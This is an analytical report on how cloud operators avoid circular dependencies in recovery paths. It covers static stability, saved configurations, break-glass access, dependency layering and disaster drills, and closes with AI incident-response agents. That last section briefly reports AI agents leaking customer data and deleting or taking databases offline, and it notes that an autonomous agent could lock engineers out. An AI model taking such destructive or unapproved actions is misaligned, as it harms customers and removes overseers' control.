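A battery can keep a console server running through a power failure, but only for a while. In October 2026, a fault kept emergency generators from supplying part of Google's europe-west2 region. Google Cloud (2026) reported that the equipment ran on batteries until they were empty. A battery also doesn't protect the server against heat. For a very important site, a company could put a second console server in another room with its own power and cooling, or keep a technician nearby.

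### Spare capacity that is already running

Static stability makes some repairs less urgent, because the service keeps working without them. AWS divides each region into Availability Zones, which are physically separate and don't share power. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* recommends having replacement servers already running in the other zones when one fails, instead of starting them afterward.

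To start a server, the control plane has to find a physical machine, connect it to the network, prepare storage, create credentials and install security rules. The new server may then have to download its settings and register with other services. Each of these steps is more likely to fail during a large outage. The surviving zones may also have too few free machines, as AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* points out.

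Suppose a service needs 300 servers and runs in three zones. If one zone fails, the other two must supply all 300, so each zone needs 150. The company therefore runs 450 servers, 50% more than the service needs. When all three zones are working, each does the work of 100 servers, or two-thirds of its capacity.

With n zones, the total capacity needed to survive the loss of one is n / (n − 1) times the normal need:

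| Zones | Servers in each zone | Total servers | Share of normal need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 600 | 200% |
| 3 | 150 | 450 | 150% |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 133% |
| 6 | 60 | 360 | 120% |

With more zones, a service needs fewer spare servers to survive the loss of one zone. To survive losing two at once, it needs n / (n − 2) times its normal number of servers, where n is the number of zones. A service that normally needs 300 servers would therefore need 900 across three zones or 450 across six.

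When a zone fails, load balancers send its traffic to the other zones. Nobody has to start anything, so the service doesn't depend directly on the control plane during the failure. Engineers still have to repair the zone, but they can do it while customers are being served. AWS's *Static stability* gives the general principle that the most reliable recovery requires the fewest changes.

Switching to a standby is also a change that can fail. During the December 2021 outage, AWS had a standby region for its public status dashboard, but network congestion interfered with the switch. Staff did not successfully update the dashboard until 8:22 am, 52 minutes after the outage began. Customers also had trouble opening support cases for almost seven hours. AWS then planned a support system that would run in several regions all the time, so it wouldn't need to switch.

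Spare servers in other zones are useless if the same fault disables every zone. AWS therefore installs each update to EC2 on different days in different zones. Load balancers may also fail to detect a bug that spoils only some of the requests in one zone. If a request passes through N services, each in a zone chosen at random from three, its chance of avoiding the bad zone is (2/3)^N, which is 44% for two services and 13% for five. If every service calls only services in its own zone, the chance stays at 67% however many services the request uses. AWS builds some of its most basic services this way, although its engineers must then manage a separate copy in each zone.

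### Keeping the last good configuration

A data plane can run without its control plane if it keeps a copy of its instructions. Each physical machine in EC2 stores the information it needs to route its customers' traffic. If the control plane fails, the machines don't receive updates about new servers, but existing connections continue.

Stored copies have to last longer than the failure. OpenAI's stored DNS answers expired during its 2024 outage. Programs could keep using expired DNS answers when no new ones arrive. Some would be wrong, but most would probably still point to working machines.

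Render, which hosts other companies' software, has tried a related design in two real failures. *Breaking down OpenAI's outage* (Mauskop, 2024) describes how a surge in memory use overloaded one of Render's Kubernetes control planes in January 2022. At first, customers only lost the ability to install new code and run scheduled jobs. Then Render's engineers restarted the control plane's machines, which also ran the DNS servers. A running DNS server could answer from memory, but it couldn't start without the control plane, so the DNS servers stayed down and customers' running programs began to fail.

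Render moved the DNS servers to machines in the data plane. When a telemetry service overwhelmed several control planes at once in May 2024, customers' programs kept running. One success is limited evidence, but this failure involved more control planes than the earlier one and did less damage.

A saved copy also helps when a new configuration causes the failure. In October 2025, an incompatible configuration spread through Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that directs web traffic to customers' sites. In a statement quoted by The Stack, Microsoft said it was blocking further changes and installing its "last known good" configuration worldwide. Many machines had to reload their settings.

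The difficulty is knowing which configuration was good. According to an unofficial account on a personal blog, *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure*, the machines crashed only after the new configuration had passed its health checks. Engineers then had to edit the saved copy by hand, and reloading took four hours. Any company could have this problem if it labels a configuration "good" before a slow fault appears. Keeping several older copies would help, as long as the rest of the system still works with them.

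Microsoft later set a target of about ten minutes for automatically returning to a good configuration. In a follow-up, it wrote that it expected recovery from typical crashes to take less than a second.

Machines without a usable copy of their configuration still need the control plane. On September 30, 2026, some newly upgraded Azure network gateways could not retrieve the configuration they required. Upgrading machines in small groups limits this risk, because the others keep running with the settings they already have.

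### Room for repair traffic

Reserving capacity for engineers keeps their commands from competing with other traffic during an overload. Suppose a control server can answer 1,000 requests per second but receives 10,000, and it chooses among them at random. Each command from an engineer has a one-in-ten chance of success, so a repair that needs 30 commands takes about 300 attempts. If each of the 270 failures takes 30 seconds, the engineer waits about two and a quarter hours. If the server reserves 1% of its capacity for engineers, they can send ten commands per second and finish in a few seconds, and the other 99% remains available for other requests.

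Kubernetes has a feature for dividing its API servers' capacity in this way, which lets administrators give their own commands priority over requests from programs that collect measurements. OpenAI doesn't mention this feature in its account of the 2024 outage, so outsiders can't tell whether the company was using it. The feature works only while a server can still sort its requests, so it doesn't help if the server has run out of memory and crashed.

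The capacity reserved for engineers' commands has to cover everything those commands pass through. If engineers must sign in first and the sign-in service is overloaded, their commands never reach the reserved capacity. Companies also need to restrict who can use that capacity, because many teams could reasonably claim that their traffic is urgent.

Diagnostic tools need a limit on the capacity they can use, as well as capacity reserved for them. When Cloudflare's network failed in November 2025, its debugging systems automatically added information to each error report. There were so many errors that this used a lot of processing power and slowed the network further (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). Cloudflare planned to stop error reports from using so much capacity.

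### Building in layers

Atlassian tried to remove circular dependencies from its whole platform, which runs more than 2,000 services. One was between Micros, which installs most of Atlassian's software, and Artifactory, which stores the software packages. In 2021, Micros was used to install Artifactory but needed packages from Artifactory to work. If both had gone down together, engineers could not have restored either one in the normal way.

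In 2022, Atlassian began a program to remove such loops. Engineers asked hundreds of service owners what their services needed and classified each dependency as hard or soft. A service can't work without a hard dependency, such as its network, but can run for a while without a soft one, such as logging. They then arranged the services in numbered layers, with AWS at the bottom and products such as Jira at the top. A service may have hard dependencies only on lower layers.

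This rule makes a loop of hard dependencies impossible, because each step in a chain of dependencies leads to a lower-numbered layer and the chain can never return to its starting point. Engineers can also follow the layers from the bottom up during a cold start.

Drawing the layers exposed some awkward dependencies. The networking team worked at layer 4 but kept the code for rebuilding the network in storage systems at layers 17 and 36. Atlassian's engineers built a simple system at a low layer to keep copies of such code. They also moved Artifactory from Micros to Kubernetes, so Kubernetes can now restore Artifactory, and engineers can then use Artifactory to restore Micros.

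Layering removes direct dependencies and keeps repair instructions out of the system that fails. But it took Atlassian four years and required six new platform services. Atlassian removed hundreds of circular dependencies but deliberately left some low-risk ones, along with many soft ones, which can still slow a repair. All the layers also rely on AWS, so they offer little help if AWS's own control plane is down.

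Atlassian tested the design by building a separate platform from scratch for government customers. This is good evidence that the platform can start in the right order. Restoring the main platform would be harder, because it is much larger and already holds customers' data.

### Cloudflare's break-glass access

Break-glass access lets certain people bypass the normal sign-in or approval process in an emergency, so that an outage doesn't also lock out the people who need to repair the system. Cloudflare already had procedures for this in November 2025, but few of its staff could use them.

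Cloudflare's network handles traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. At 11:05 UTC on November 18, its engineers changed the permissions on a database. The database began returning duplicate entries for a file that Cloudflare uses to recognize automated visitors. The duplicates pushed the file past the 200-entry limit of the software that reads it, and the software crashed when it tried to read the file. Visitors to many websites saw error pages.

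Cloudflare generated the file every five minutes from a database that engineers had only partly updated, so some copies were good and others bad. The network therefore recovered and failed again, which led the engineers to suspect an attack. Cloudflare had sensibly put its status page on another company's equipment, but the page also went down for an unrelated reason, which made an attack seem more likely. By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file was responsible, and by 14:30 they had installed a good copy everywhere.

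Many customers could not change their settings during the outage. The login page for Cloudflare's dashboard used Turnstile, the company's tool for checking that a visitor is human, and Turnstile was down. Prince dates the first period of login trouble from 11:30 to 13:10 and a second from 14:40 to 15:30, when so many people tried to log in that they overwhelmed the dashboard. Customers who were already signed in could still use the dashboard.

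Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month after the November outage, reports that security systems also kept staff from the tools they needed, both in that outage and in a 25-minute one on December 5. In some cases, circular dependencies slowed them down too. Cloudflare didn't say how much time this added. In November, the engineers spent about two hours working out the cause, partly because they suspected an attack, so the access problems explain only some of the delay.

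Cloudflare uses its own security products to protect its internal tools, so a failure of its network can block the people who need to repair it from using those tools. In its 2026 follow-up, Cloudflare wrote that only a handful of people could use the old emergency routes, which gave access to few tools. Engineers reviewed which tools they needed to observe, debug and change the network. They then created backup authorization for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees took part in a drill using these backups in April 2026.

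The December plan had called for removing circular dependencies or providing a quick way to bypass them. The new emergency routes are bypasses, and Cloudflare still uses its own products for everyday access. This keeps the benefits of those products, but the company now has to maintain the emergency routes too. Credentials can expire, and an emergency script can start to depend on a new service without anybody noticing.

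Logging can create another circular dependency. Companies want a record of every emergency sign-in, but if the emergency console won't open without the central log, it will fail whenever the log does. The console could instead keep a record on its own disk and send it to the central log later.

### Does emergency access help attackers?

A way around the normal security checks is valuable to an intruder, and it becomes harder to protect as more people can use it. Suppose each person with emergency credentials has a 0.1% chance per year of having them stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 0.5% with five people and about 18% with 200.

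Cloudflare accepted some of this risk when it gave more people emergency access. That was reasonable, because credentials that only a few people hold may be unavailable when an outage begins. But a company can reduce the risk by requiring two of the 200 people for every emergency action. An intruder would then need two sets of credentials, and the chance that thieves obtained at least two in a year would be about 1.7%. The real risk would be higher if one attack could steal several people's credentials. Engineers would also have to reach a colleague before they could act.

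A company can also limit what emergency credentials allow. OpenAI's engineers needed to remove a program they had just installed, and Cloudflare's needed to restore an earlier file. In both cases, permission to inspect the system and reverse recent changes would have covered most of the repair. An intruder with these credentials could still do damage by reversing a security fix, so each use of them should alert other staff immediately.

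With these limits, emergency access is usually worth the risk for a company whose normal sign-in depends on the service it may have to repair. The case is weaker for a small company that can send someone to its machines instead.

Customers have a similar choice. During Cloudflare's outage, those with API tokens could still make changes, because the tokens let programs do so without the login page. A long-lived token would be useful in the next outage, but it is one more secret that someone could steal.

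### Using a second provider

Another common response to an outage is to buy the same service from two companies. Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) includes advice to use several DNS providers and to watch for dependence on any single supplier.

Using two providers can protect against a fault inside one of them, such as Cloudflare's oversized file. But the customer has to keep settings consistent across both, and the two may offer different features. A website that moves away from Cloudflare in a hurry also loses the rules that block attacks, unless the owner has already set up similar ones elsewhere. As Ford warned, the two providers may also share a supplier.

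Switching to a second provider can also depend on the provider that failed. A customer that needed Cloudflare's dashboard to redirect its traffic during the November 2025 outage could not have switched until it could log in. A customer can avoid this by managing its domain names through a third company, or by having both providers serve some traffic all the time.

A second DNS provider is often worth having, because the records are fairly easy to copy and both providers can answer queries every day. A second provider for a whole application is much harder to justify, because the data and security rules have to match in both places. Static stability within one provider may protect such an application better for the same money, although it can't help if that provider fails everywhere at once.

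### Is an unused fallback worse than none?

In AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, the AWS engineer Jacob Gabrielson argues that fallbacks, which are different ways of getting the same result when the normal way fails, can do more harm than good. Sending a request to another copy of the same service is failover, which AWS considers much safer. Gabrielson had been making this case for a long time, and a 2019 blog post with the same title traces the article to a 2006 internal Amazon document called *Modes Considered Harmful*.

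Gabrielson's main example is an Amazon outage from around 2001. The company's website had begun to show shipping speeds, which it took from a supply chain database. The database could not keep up, so engineers put a cache on each web server. If a cache failed, its server queried the database directly.

The fallback worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every web server then queried the database, which locked up, and the whole website went down. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, so they stopped too. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see shipping speeds.

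Testing the failure of one cache would not have revealed the problem, because the database could handle the extra load from one server. Gabrielson argues that fallbacks are generally hard to test for this reason, and that their bugs can stay hidden for years. A fallback is also usually worse than the normal method in some way, or engineers would use it all the time. Gabrielson therefore prefers to spend the effort on making the normal method more reliable.

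AWS can avoid some fallbacks by delivering data before anybody needs it. For example, programs on EC2 need credentials to use other AWS services, so AWS sends these to each server in advance. Because the credentials stay valid for many hours, the programs keep working if deliveries stop. However, a stolen credential may also stay valid for longer.

Gabrielson's argument is persuasive for automatic fallbacks that move a large amount of traffic, but less so for recovery paths that engineers use. A console server starts no work by itself, and a few people typing commands add little load. If the server fails, the engineers have usually lost only the time they spent trying it. It can do harm if an intruder gets in or if someone uses it to skip a necessary check, but a company can limit both risks.

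Some fallbacks for customers are also reasonable. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* recommends a few. For example, if a main database is down, a service can read from copies and hold new data in a queue until the database returns. This is safer than Amazon's 2001 fallback because it takes load off the failed part instead of sending more load to another part. The queue still has to be large enough, and the database needs protection from the backlog once it is running again.

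After the November outage, Cloudflare adopted a fallback it calls "fail stale". A machine that can't read a new configuration keeps using the old one. If it has no old one, it either lets traffic through with reduced features or blocks it, depending on which is safer for that product. Keeping the old file requires no extra capacity and no contact with another system, so most of Gabrielson's objections hardly apply here.

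The remaining objection is that people don't notice faults in something they rarely use. When a fallback is unavoidable, Gabrielson recommends using it constantly alongside the normal method, so that it effectively becomes failover. Atlassian's engineers, for example, now build software every day from the company's copies of important code, so they would quickly notice if the copies stopped working. However, regular use doesn't expose every fault. The code that failed to slow connection attempts at AWS in 2021 had run for many years.

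Some recovery tools can't be in full use every day. Atlassian built a simple backup logging system that low-level services would use only in a disaster. A trickle of artificial log entries passes through it to confirm that it works. This test would reveal an expired credential or a broken connection, but not whether the backup could handle the logs from many services failing at once.

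## How can an operator know that the recovery path will work?

A recovery path can look complete and still fail the first time anyone uses it. This happened at Google in September 2012, after the rush for a new WiFi password overwhelmed the password manager and then its backup copy. *The Intersection of Security and Reliability*, a chapter of O'Reilly's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, describes how engineers tried to restart the password manager.

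The engineer on call in New York didn't know that restarting the password manager required a smart card. Google kept these cards in safes at several offices, but not in New York. A colleague in Australia went to get one but couldn't open the safe, because its combination was stored in the password manager that was down. Another colleague, in California, had memorized the combination to a safe there and took out a card, but the restart still failed with an obscure error message.

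The engineers in Australia then opened their safe with a power drill. This took an hour, and their cards produced the same error. After another hour, the team realized that the card was in the reader the wrong way around. They had taken a green light on the reader to mean that the card was inserted correctly. They turned the card over and the password manager restarted.

A dependency graph could have revealed the loop through the safe, but probably not the problem with the card reader. One practice restart could have revealed both. But if the colleague in California had run it, the loop would have stayed hidden, because that person knew the safe's combination by heart.

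### Rebuilding a service from nothing

Belljar, whose emergency tools helped Meta restart its scheduler after the Twine incident, also tests recovery procedures. According to Meta (2022), it gives engineers a few virtual machines and blocks all network traffic on them, even between programs on the same machine. The team responsible for a service lists the systems it expects to be available during a recovery, such as DNS or a particular storage cluster, and Belljar makes only those available. It then runs the team's recovery commands and checks whether the service has started properly. Teams can repeat the test on every new version before releasing it.

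Starting with nothing available avoids many tests. If a service might depend on any of 1,000 others, engineers would need 1,000 tests to remove them one at a time and another 499,500 to remove every pair. If the service can start with only the ten services on its list, a single test shows that it doesn't need the other 990 to start.

Many teams found dependencies they hadn't known about. Routine upgrades of the Python programming language had made some recovery tools depend on obscure services. New permission checks had made emergency tools depend on Meta's web servers, and logging software could stop the tools that start programs. None of these changes had anything to do with recovery, so a reviewer could easily have approved them.

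Belljar also writes a new copy of the runbook each time a test passes, so the instructions stay current. But each team lists only what its own service needs directly, so services that depend on each other in a longer loop can all pass their tests and still be unable to start together. Meta therefore began combining the lists into one graph, where engineers can look for such loops. This graph did not match the one Meta built by tracing calls between running services, so watching everyday traffic is a poor substitute for testing recovery.

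The dependency loop behind the Twine incident reached production even though Meta already had Belljar. Lopreiato and colleagues don't explain why. Each part may have been able to start in a test, since the mistake was in which scheduler managed the data store in production. *Lights Out, Systems On* (Meta, 2026) says that Belljar tests catch most, if not all, such loops in Twine's control plane before release. Meta keeps a separate recovery kit for breaking any that remain, which is sensible given the Twine incident.

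### Restoring real data

A service that starts from nothing may still have no usable data, so operators also need to test their backups. A full test loads a backup into a working copy of the service and runs a realistic workload on it. Voice of the DBA's *Expect the Unexpected with DiRT* (2019), by a database administrator, recalls tests at several companies that often fell short of a full test. Staff practiced recovering systems that they never expected to take over the real workload. The author considered these tests better than nothing.

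In a fictionalized account of a Google exercise, an engineer doing a routine database restore follows the instructions and discovers that one command now needs extra information. The temporary storage area is also too small, because the database has grown since somebody wrote the instructions. The backup itself is fine, but engineers would have missed both problems if they had checked only that it existed.

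The test should also measure how long a restore takes and how many restores can run at once. Atlassian could reliably restore a single site in 2022, but it could infer little from that about restoring 883.

### Blocking loops in deployment scripts

GitHub stores its own source code on github.com, so an outage could cut its engineers off from the code they need to repair the site. GitHub keeps a second copy of the code, and finished builds it can use to return to an earlier version. But the scripts that install software can create new circular dependencies.

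In GitHub's example, a database failure stops github.com from serving downloads, and engineers must run a script on each database machine to repair it. The script might download a tool from GitHub, or run an installed tool that checks GitHub for updates and hangs when it gets no answer. It might also call another internal service that needs something from GitHub.

Teams used to look for these circular dependencies by reading their own scripts, and often found them only during an outage. GitHub's engineers used eBPF, which runs small programs inside the core of the Linux operating system, to filter only the deployment script's network traffic. They couldn't test by cutting the machines off from github.com because the machines were also serving customers. The filter blocks requests to listed domains and records which command made them, so the team can fix the dependency before an outage.

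This should catch the script's own requests, including those from a tool looking for updates. A loop through another service is harder to catch, because that service makes the request to GitHub from outside the script. The filter would stop the script only if the other service were also on the list. Belljar, by contrast, blocks everything by default except what the team has listed. But GitHub's filter runs during real deployments, so it checks what scripts do on production machines.

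### Drills that take tools away

Google has run disaster exercises since 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012), by the program's manager, describes an exercise in which staff simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, by shutting down a data center and disconnecting the campus.

Some teams tried to move their services from the data center to their office workstations, but the workstations were unreachable. The loss of the data center also broke sign-in in unexpected ways and locked most teams out of their workstations.

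Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over the alerts, but redirecting them required a system that the simulated earthquake had disabled. An approval system still worked, but all the important approvers were in Mountain View, and only they could name replacements.

Google also tested its emergency communications plan. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and the organizers learned that the line could hold only 40 callers.

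Google keeps experts and managers out of some exercises. This makes those exercises more realistic, because the person who remembers a safe's combination may be asleep or on a plane during a real outage.

Operators can also exclude tools from a drill. In February 2017, an outage logged millions of people out of their Google accounts. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) reports that Google's teams had expected to coordinate the repair through Hangouts and Meet, which relied on those accounts. A drill that banned both products could have exposed the problem beforehand.

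Chat, normal sign-in, the main network and DNS can be missing in 15 different combinations, so testing each one in a quarterly drill would take almost four years. Removing all four at once is a good shortcut, because a team that can manage without any of them can usually manage with some. But a tool that partly works can cause problems that a missing one doesn't, as with the update check that hangs in GitHub's example.

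Some drills test the people and programs that rely on a service. Google's programs use a service called Chubby to coordinate, for example to agree on which copy of a program is in charge. Chubby's worldwide version failed so rarely that engineers began building services that couldn't work without it, and those services failed when it did.

Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains that the company responded with planned outages. If Chubby has been more reliable than its target in a quarter, engineers take it down on purpose. With a target of 99.99%, for instance, they could take it down for about 13 minutes in a quarter without missing the target. Teams that have mistakenly come to depend on it find out soon afterward, and the Chubby engineers can end the outage at any time.

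### What a successful test leaves out

A drill can only test the kind of failure its designers choose. For about ten years, Meta practiced losing a region (a group of data center buildings on one site) by disconnecting it from the rest of the company's network while the machines stayed on. According to Meta (2023), a threat to Europe's electricity supply in the winter of 2022 led the company to practice shutting down a whole region and restarting it.

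In the first version of this test, Twine was supposed to tell other programs to stop, but it responded to the same shutdown signal and stopped too early, leaving some of them running. Years of disconnecting regions had not revealed this fault because nobody had sent the signal to a whole region before. Meta later allowed Twine's control plane to ignore power-related shutdown signals.

Meta now tests recovery by cutting the power to large regions without warning. A region is typically 50 to 60 times the size of the units whose failure Meta's systems could already handle. Millions of services have to start at once and find one another, which a Belljar test on a few machines can't reproduce. Scale was also a problem for AWS in 2017, when S3's growth slowed its restart. As of June 2026, Meta's power tests had mostly covered storage and databases, and it was still preparing to run them with live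 user traffic.

Meta has also disconnected two regions at once. It is unlikely ever to run a drill that disconnects all of them, as a command accidentally did in 2021, because that would take its services offline for everyone. To assess recovery from a loss of that size, operators have to combine tests of smaller parts with a dependency graph, and some uncertainty will remain.

Even a perfect test describes the system only on the day of the test. Google's *Testing for Reliability* lists a completely unchanged system as one condition under which past reliability is a good guide to the future. Large companies change their software constantly. Suppose there is a 1% chance each week that somebody adds a dependency that breaks the recovery path, and that every test finds the problem so that engineers can fix it immediately:

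| Time between tests | Chance that the path is broken just before a test | Average chance that it is broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1% | 0.5% |
| 13 weeks | 12% | 6% |
| 52 weeks | 41% | 22% |

With a yearly drill, the path would be broken more than a fifth of the time. Automatic checks at each release are therefore better for catching new dependencies, and the yearly drill can focus on what automation can't check, such as whether people can find the conference call. Krishnan similarly recommends testing individual services constantly and holding large exercises for complicated failures that involve several teams.

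### Drills that cause outages

The payments company Stripe tested a group of servers running Redis, a program that stores data, by abruptly stopping the main one. Another server should have taken over, but Stripe lost all the data in the group, according to a passage quoted in *The Verification of a Distributed System*. *Learning to Embrace Failure* describes an exercise at a large online retailer's data center, shortly before the holiday shopping season, after which engineers worked around the clock for three days to recover.

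Google's exercises have also caused accidental outages and sometimes lost the company money. Krishnan writes that, as a precaution, experts from different teams review every test beforehand, and each test must have a plan for undoing it. Staff in a command center watch all the tests and can stop one that goes wrong. If a team already knows that its service would fail, it can have the service excused and counted as a failure, but it can't have a service excused by claiming that it would pass.

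An operator can first run a new test in an isolated copy of the system, although the copy's settings may differ from the real ones. Meta introduced its power tests in stages, starting with regions that were not yet in use and "shadow" regions that imitated real ones, then moving to its newest and smallest working regions, and finally to large ones. The company also decided beforehand that it would accept brief errors and a limited number of failed server racks, but not lost data or lasting effects outside the region.

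Whether a drill is worth the risk depends on how likely it is to do harm. Suppose it has a 5% chance of causing a one-hour outage, an average loss of three minutes of service. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of an outage that requires the recovery path before the next drill, a 20% chance that the path is broken, and that a working path would shorten that outage by seven hours (420 minutes). If the drill leads engineers to fix a broken path, it saves 0.1 × 0.2 × 420, or about eight minutes on average, so it is worthwhile. It wouldn't be if it had a 15% chance of causing the one-hour outage, because the average loss would then be nine minutes.

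This comparison is slightly unfair to drills, because the people who can repair an accidental outage during a drill are already watching. An untested recovery procedure can also do damage when engineers first use it in an emergency. Walcer and colleagues report that during a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016, engineers tried a risky method of reducing load that made the failure spread.

### Do drills shorten real outages?

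There is good evidence that drills find faults, but much weaker evidence of how much time they save. The Twine incident is one of the better cases. Lopreiato and colleagues believe it would have been substantially worse if Meta had not already built and tested its emergency tools. That is plausible, because the engineers could not reverse the change in the normal way. But Meta introduced mandatory drills for the team only after this incident, so it is better evidence for testing tools than for rehearsing people. In Facebook's 2021 outage, practice helped with the restart but did little about the lockout.

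GitHub credits the removal of circular dependencies with faster recovery but gives no figures. Google gives figures for its conference call, but they only show that staff did better in the second drill than in the first. Voice of the DBA reports that administrators who practice recovery more often seem to perform better in emergencies. Practice may not be the reason, since companies that schedule drills may also hire more experienced people and maintain their systems better.

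Cloudflare had something close to a natural experiment when the same data center lost power twice in less than five months. In *Major data center power failure (again)*, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman stress how much the company had changed between the two failures. Those changes make it hard to isolate the effect of practice. The staff had also recently been through a real outage, which may have taught them more than any drill.

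In a post on the blog Kitchen Soap (2011), the engineer John Allspaw argued that drills don't recreate the mental strain of a real failure, when people have to make sense of something unfamiliar. This is a serious objection to drills with a known cause and a written solution. It applies less to checking whether a card opens a safe, which has a yes-or-no result. Google's experience also suggests that drills have limits. After the company had run them for six years, Krishnan told Network Computing that Hurricane Sandy had "corrected a lot of our assumptions".

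A large company could get better evidence of whether practice helps by choosing at random which teams practice first, then comparing how long they and the others take to regain access in real outages. This might take many years because lockouts are rare. A surprise drill for both groups would give an answer sooner, but it would measure how well people handle drills rather than real outages.

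## What new shared faults appear when AI agents do the repair work?

The tools that a drill can take away from engineers now include AI agents, which do some of the repair work. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools, with little step-by-step direction. It can search logs far faster than a person, but it needs a working model, a network, credentials and monitoring data, and the outage may have removed one of them.

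### From reading alerts to changing systems

AWS released its DevOps Agent, since renamed Ops Agent, in March 2026. When an alert or support ticket arrives, the agent groups it with related alarms and compares the monitoring data with recent software changes. AWS says the agent then proposes an exact operation, with steps for undoing it, and waits for a person to approve.

The agent could only read data until August 25, 2026, when AWS let it make changes. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (Takayama, 2026) describes a test that week on a demonstration application with a faulty network route. The agent found the fault, asked for approval and added the correct route, and the application recovered.

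Microsoft's equivalent is Azure SRE Agent, named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running. Customers can choose a read-only mode, a Review mode in which a person approves every change, or an Autonomous mode in which the agent acts immediately. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it ran more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services and they had mitigated over 35,000 incidents.

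InfoQ (2026) reported that Google's database agent also makes repairs once engineers approve them. Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist release notes* describe a more limited agent that investigates alerts in the background without changing anything. Malesevic and Heiser write in *AI in SRE* that some agents inside Google already mitigate problems without approval.

A smaller company, NeuBird, went further in December 2026 by making its agent the incident commander, the person who normally coordinates a response. NeuBird's president told interviewers that some customers had been receiving millions of alerts a day, and that one had used a 900-person Slack channel to sort out incidents (Stevens, 2026, *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*).

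### What an agent needs during an outage

Azure SRE Agent can use models from OpenAI or from Anthropic, another AI company. It also needs several other things, all of which have failed for somebody in a past outage:

| The agent needs | In Azure SRE Agent | An outage that removed or impaired something similar |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model | OpenAI's or Anthropic's models | Anthropic's Claude models, August 2026 |
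| A cloud to run on | Azure | AWS's Northern Virginia region, October 2025 |
| A network route | Connections to Microsoft's domains and to outside tools | Facebook, October 2021 |
| A way to sign in | An Azure managed identity | Azure managed identities, February 2026 |
| Monitoring data | Application Insights and other sources | Roblox, October 2021 |
| Approval, in Review mode | The agent's portal or a chat | Microsoft Teams, November 2026 |

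Sign-in matters more now that the agent works across several clouds. According to Microsoft's *azure sre agent*, a page of product announcements, the agent can investigate systems on AWS and Google Cloud, but it signs in to both through an Azure managed identity. In a failure like the one in February 2026, when a traffic spike overwhelmed the service behind those identities, an agent that needed new credentials could lose access to all three clouds, even if AWS and Google Cloud were working normally.

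A customer's own network can also keep the agent from working. Microsoft warns that some corporate security filters block the agent's domain by default. Microsoft's *Network Controls* adds that if the network can't reach an outside service, any function that needs that service may be unavailable. A company that installed the agent but seldom used it might discover these problems only during an outage.

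AWS's agent also depends on AWS. It runs on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the company's platform for agents, according to InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* (2026). It receives temporary credentials for each change that a person approves. If AWS could not issue those credentials, the agent might still recommend a repair but would be unable to make it.

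Google's agents may depend on the systems they help to repair. They use Gemini, Google's AI model, and the company's standard monitoring, databases and programming interfaces. If engineers needed the agents to restore one of these, the dependency would be circular. Malesevic and Heiser explain that Google's rules address this risk by requiring an automated or manual backup for every agent and emergency plans that cover AI failures. Google also sees no need to replace conventional automation that already works well, which leaves engineers with some tools that don't need a model.

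### When the models go down

Claude had at least two long outages in August 2026. *Is Claude down for you?* (McNeal, 2026) reports that several models had trouble from about 3:00 am Eastern time on August 5, and that all of them were working again by 12:07 pm. On August 24, errors were elevated for two hours and 46 minutes. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) lists two affected services that matter for repairs, the programming agent Claude Code and the interface through which other companies' software uses the models.

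These outages clearly impaired engineers' tools, but there is no good record of how much work stopped. *You're not alone* (Sharma, 2026) reported that a growing number of users were having problems. Anthropic described "elevated errors", meaning some requests failed, and engineers may have succeeded by retrying.

Both outages affected several Claude models at once, so a second provider is a better backup than another Claude model. Azure SRE Agent used only OpenAI's models until April 2026, when Microsoft added Anthropic's (dchelupati, 2026, *Azure SRE Agent now supports multiple model providers, including Anthropic Claude*). Microsoft says that a change of provider takes effect immediately, without a restart. But somebody has to make the change in the agent's portal, so the portal must be working. Microsoft also advises customers that must keep their data in the European Union to choose OpenAI,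 so they have no easy alternative.

An outage in a large cloud region could overload a model. AWS's agent starts investigating as soon as an alert arrives, so thousands of customers' agents might begin work within minutes of one another.

*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Microsoft's November 2026 outage also affected OpenAI and Anthropic, but doesn't say how. Most of the problems were in email, so the two companies' staff may just have lost their messages, and this is not evidence that any OpenAI or Anthropic model stopped working. But *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) notes that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, went down along with Outlook and Teams. A company that had planned to use Copilot to coordinate its response would have lost the assistant, email and chat together.

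### Safeguards that block a correct repair

AI agents have leaked customers' data and taken important databases offline or deleted them, according to *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026). AWS and Microsoft therefore limit what their agents can do. AWS's agent will not delete resources, even with its operator's approval. According to Microsoft's documentation, Azure SRE Agent blocks delete commands and every command to Key Vault, where Azure customers store passwords and keys.

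These limits make an agent much less likely to destroy a database together with its backups, but they also rule out some correct repairs. In OpenAI's December 2024 outage, for example, the repair was to remove a program.

In an earlier test, Takayama deleted a rule that let the demonstration application reach its database, and ran into a different limit. The agent correctly planned to put the rule back, but AWS blocked the repair because adding such a rule was not on its list of supported changes. An engineer would have had to restore it by hand, so companies still need people with their own access and enough practice to use it.

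An agent that is banned from deleting things can still do other damage. In Autonomous mode, Azure SRE Agent can tighten security settings without human approval for each change, if the customer has given it the necessary permissions. A mistake in those settings could cut engineers off from the systems they need.

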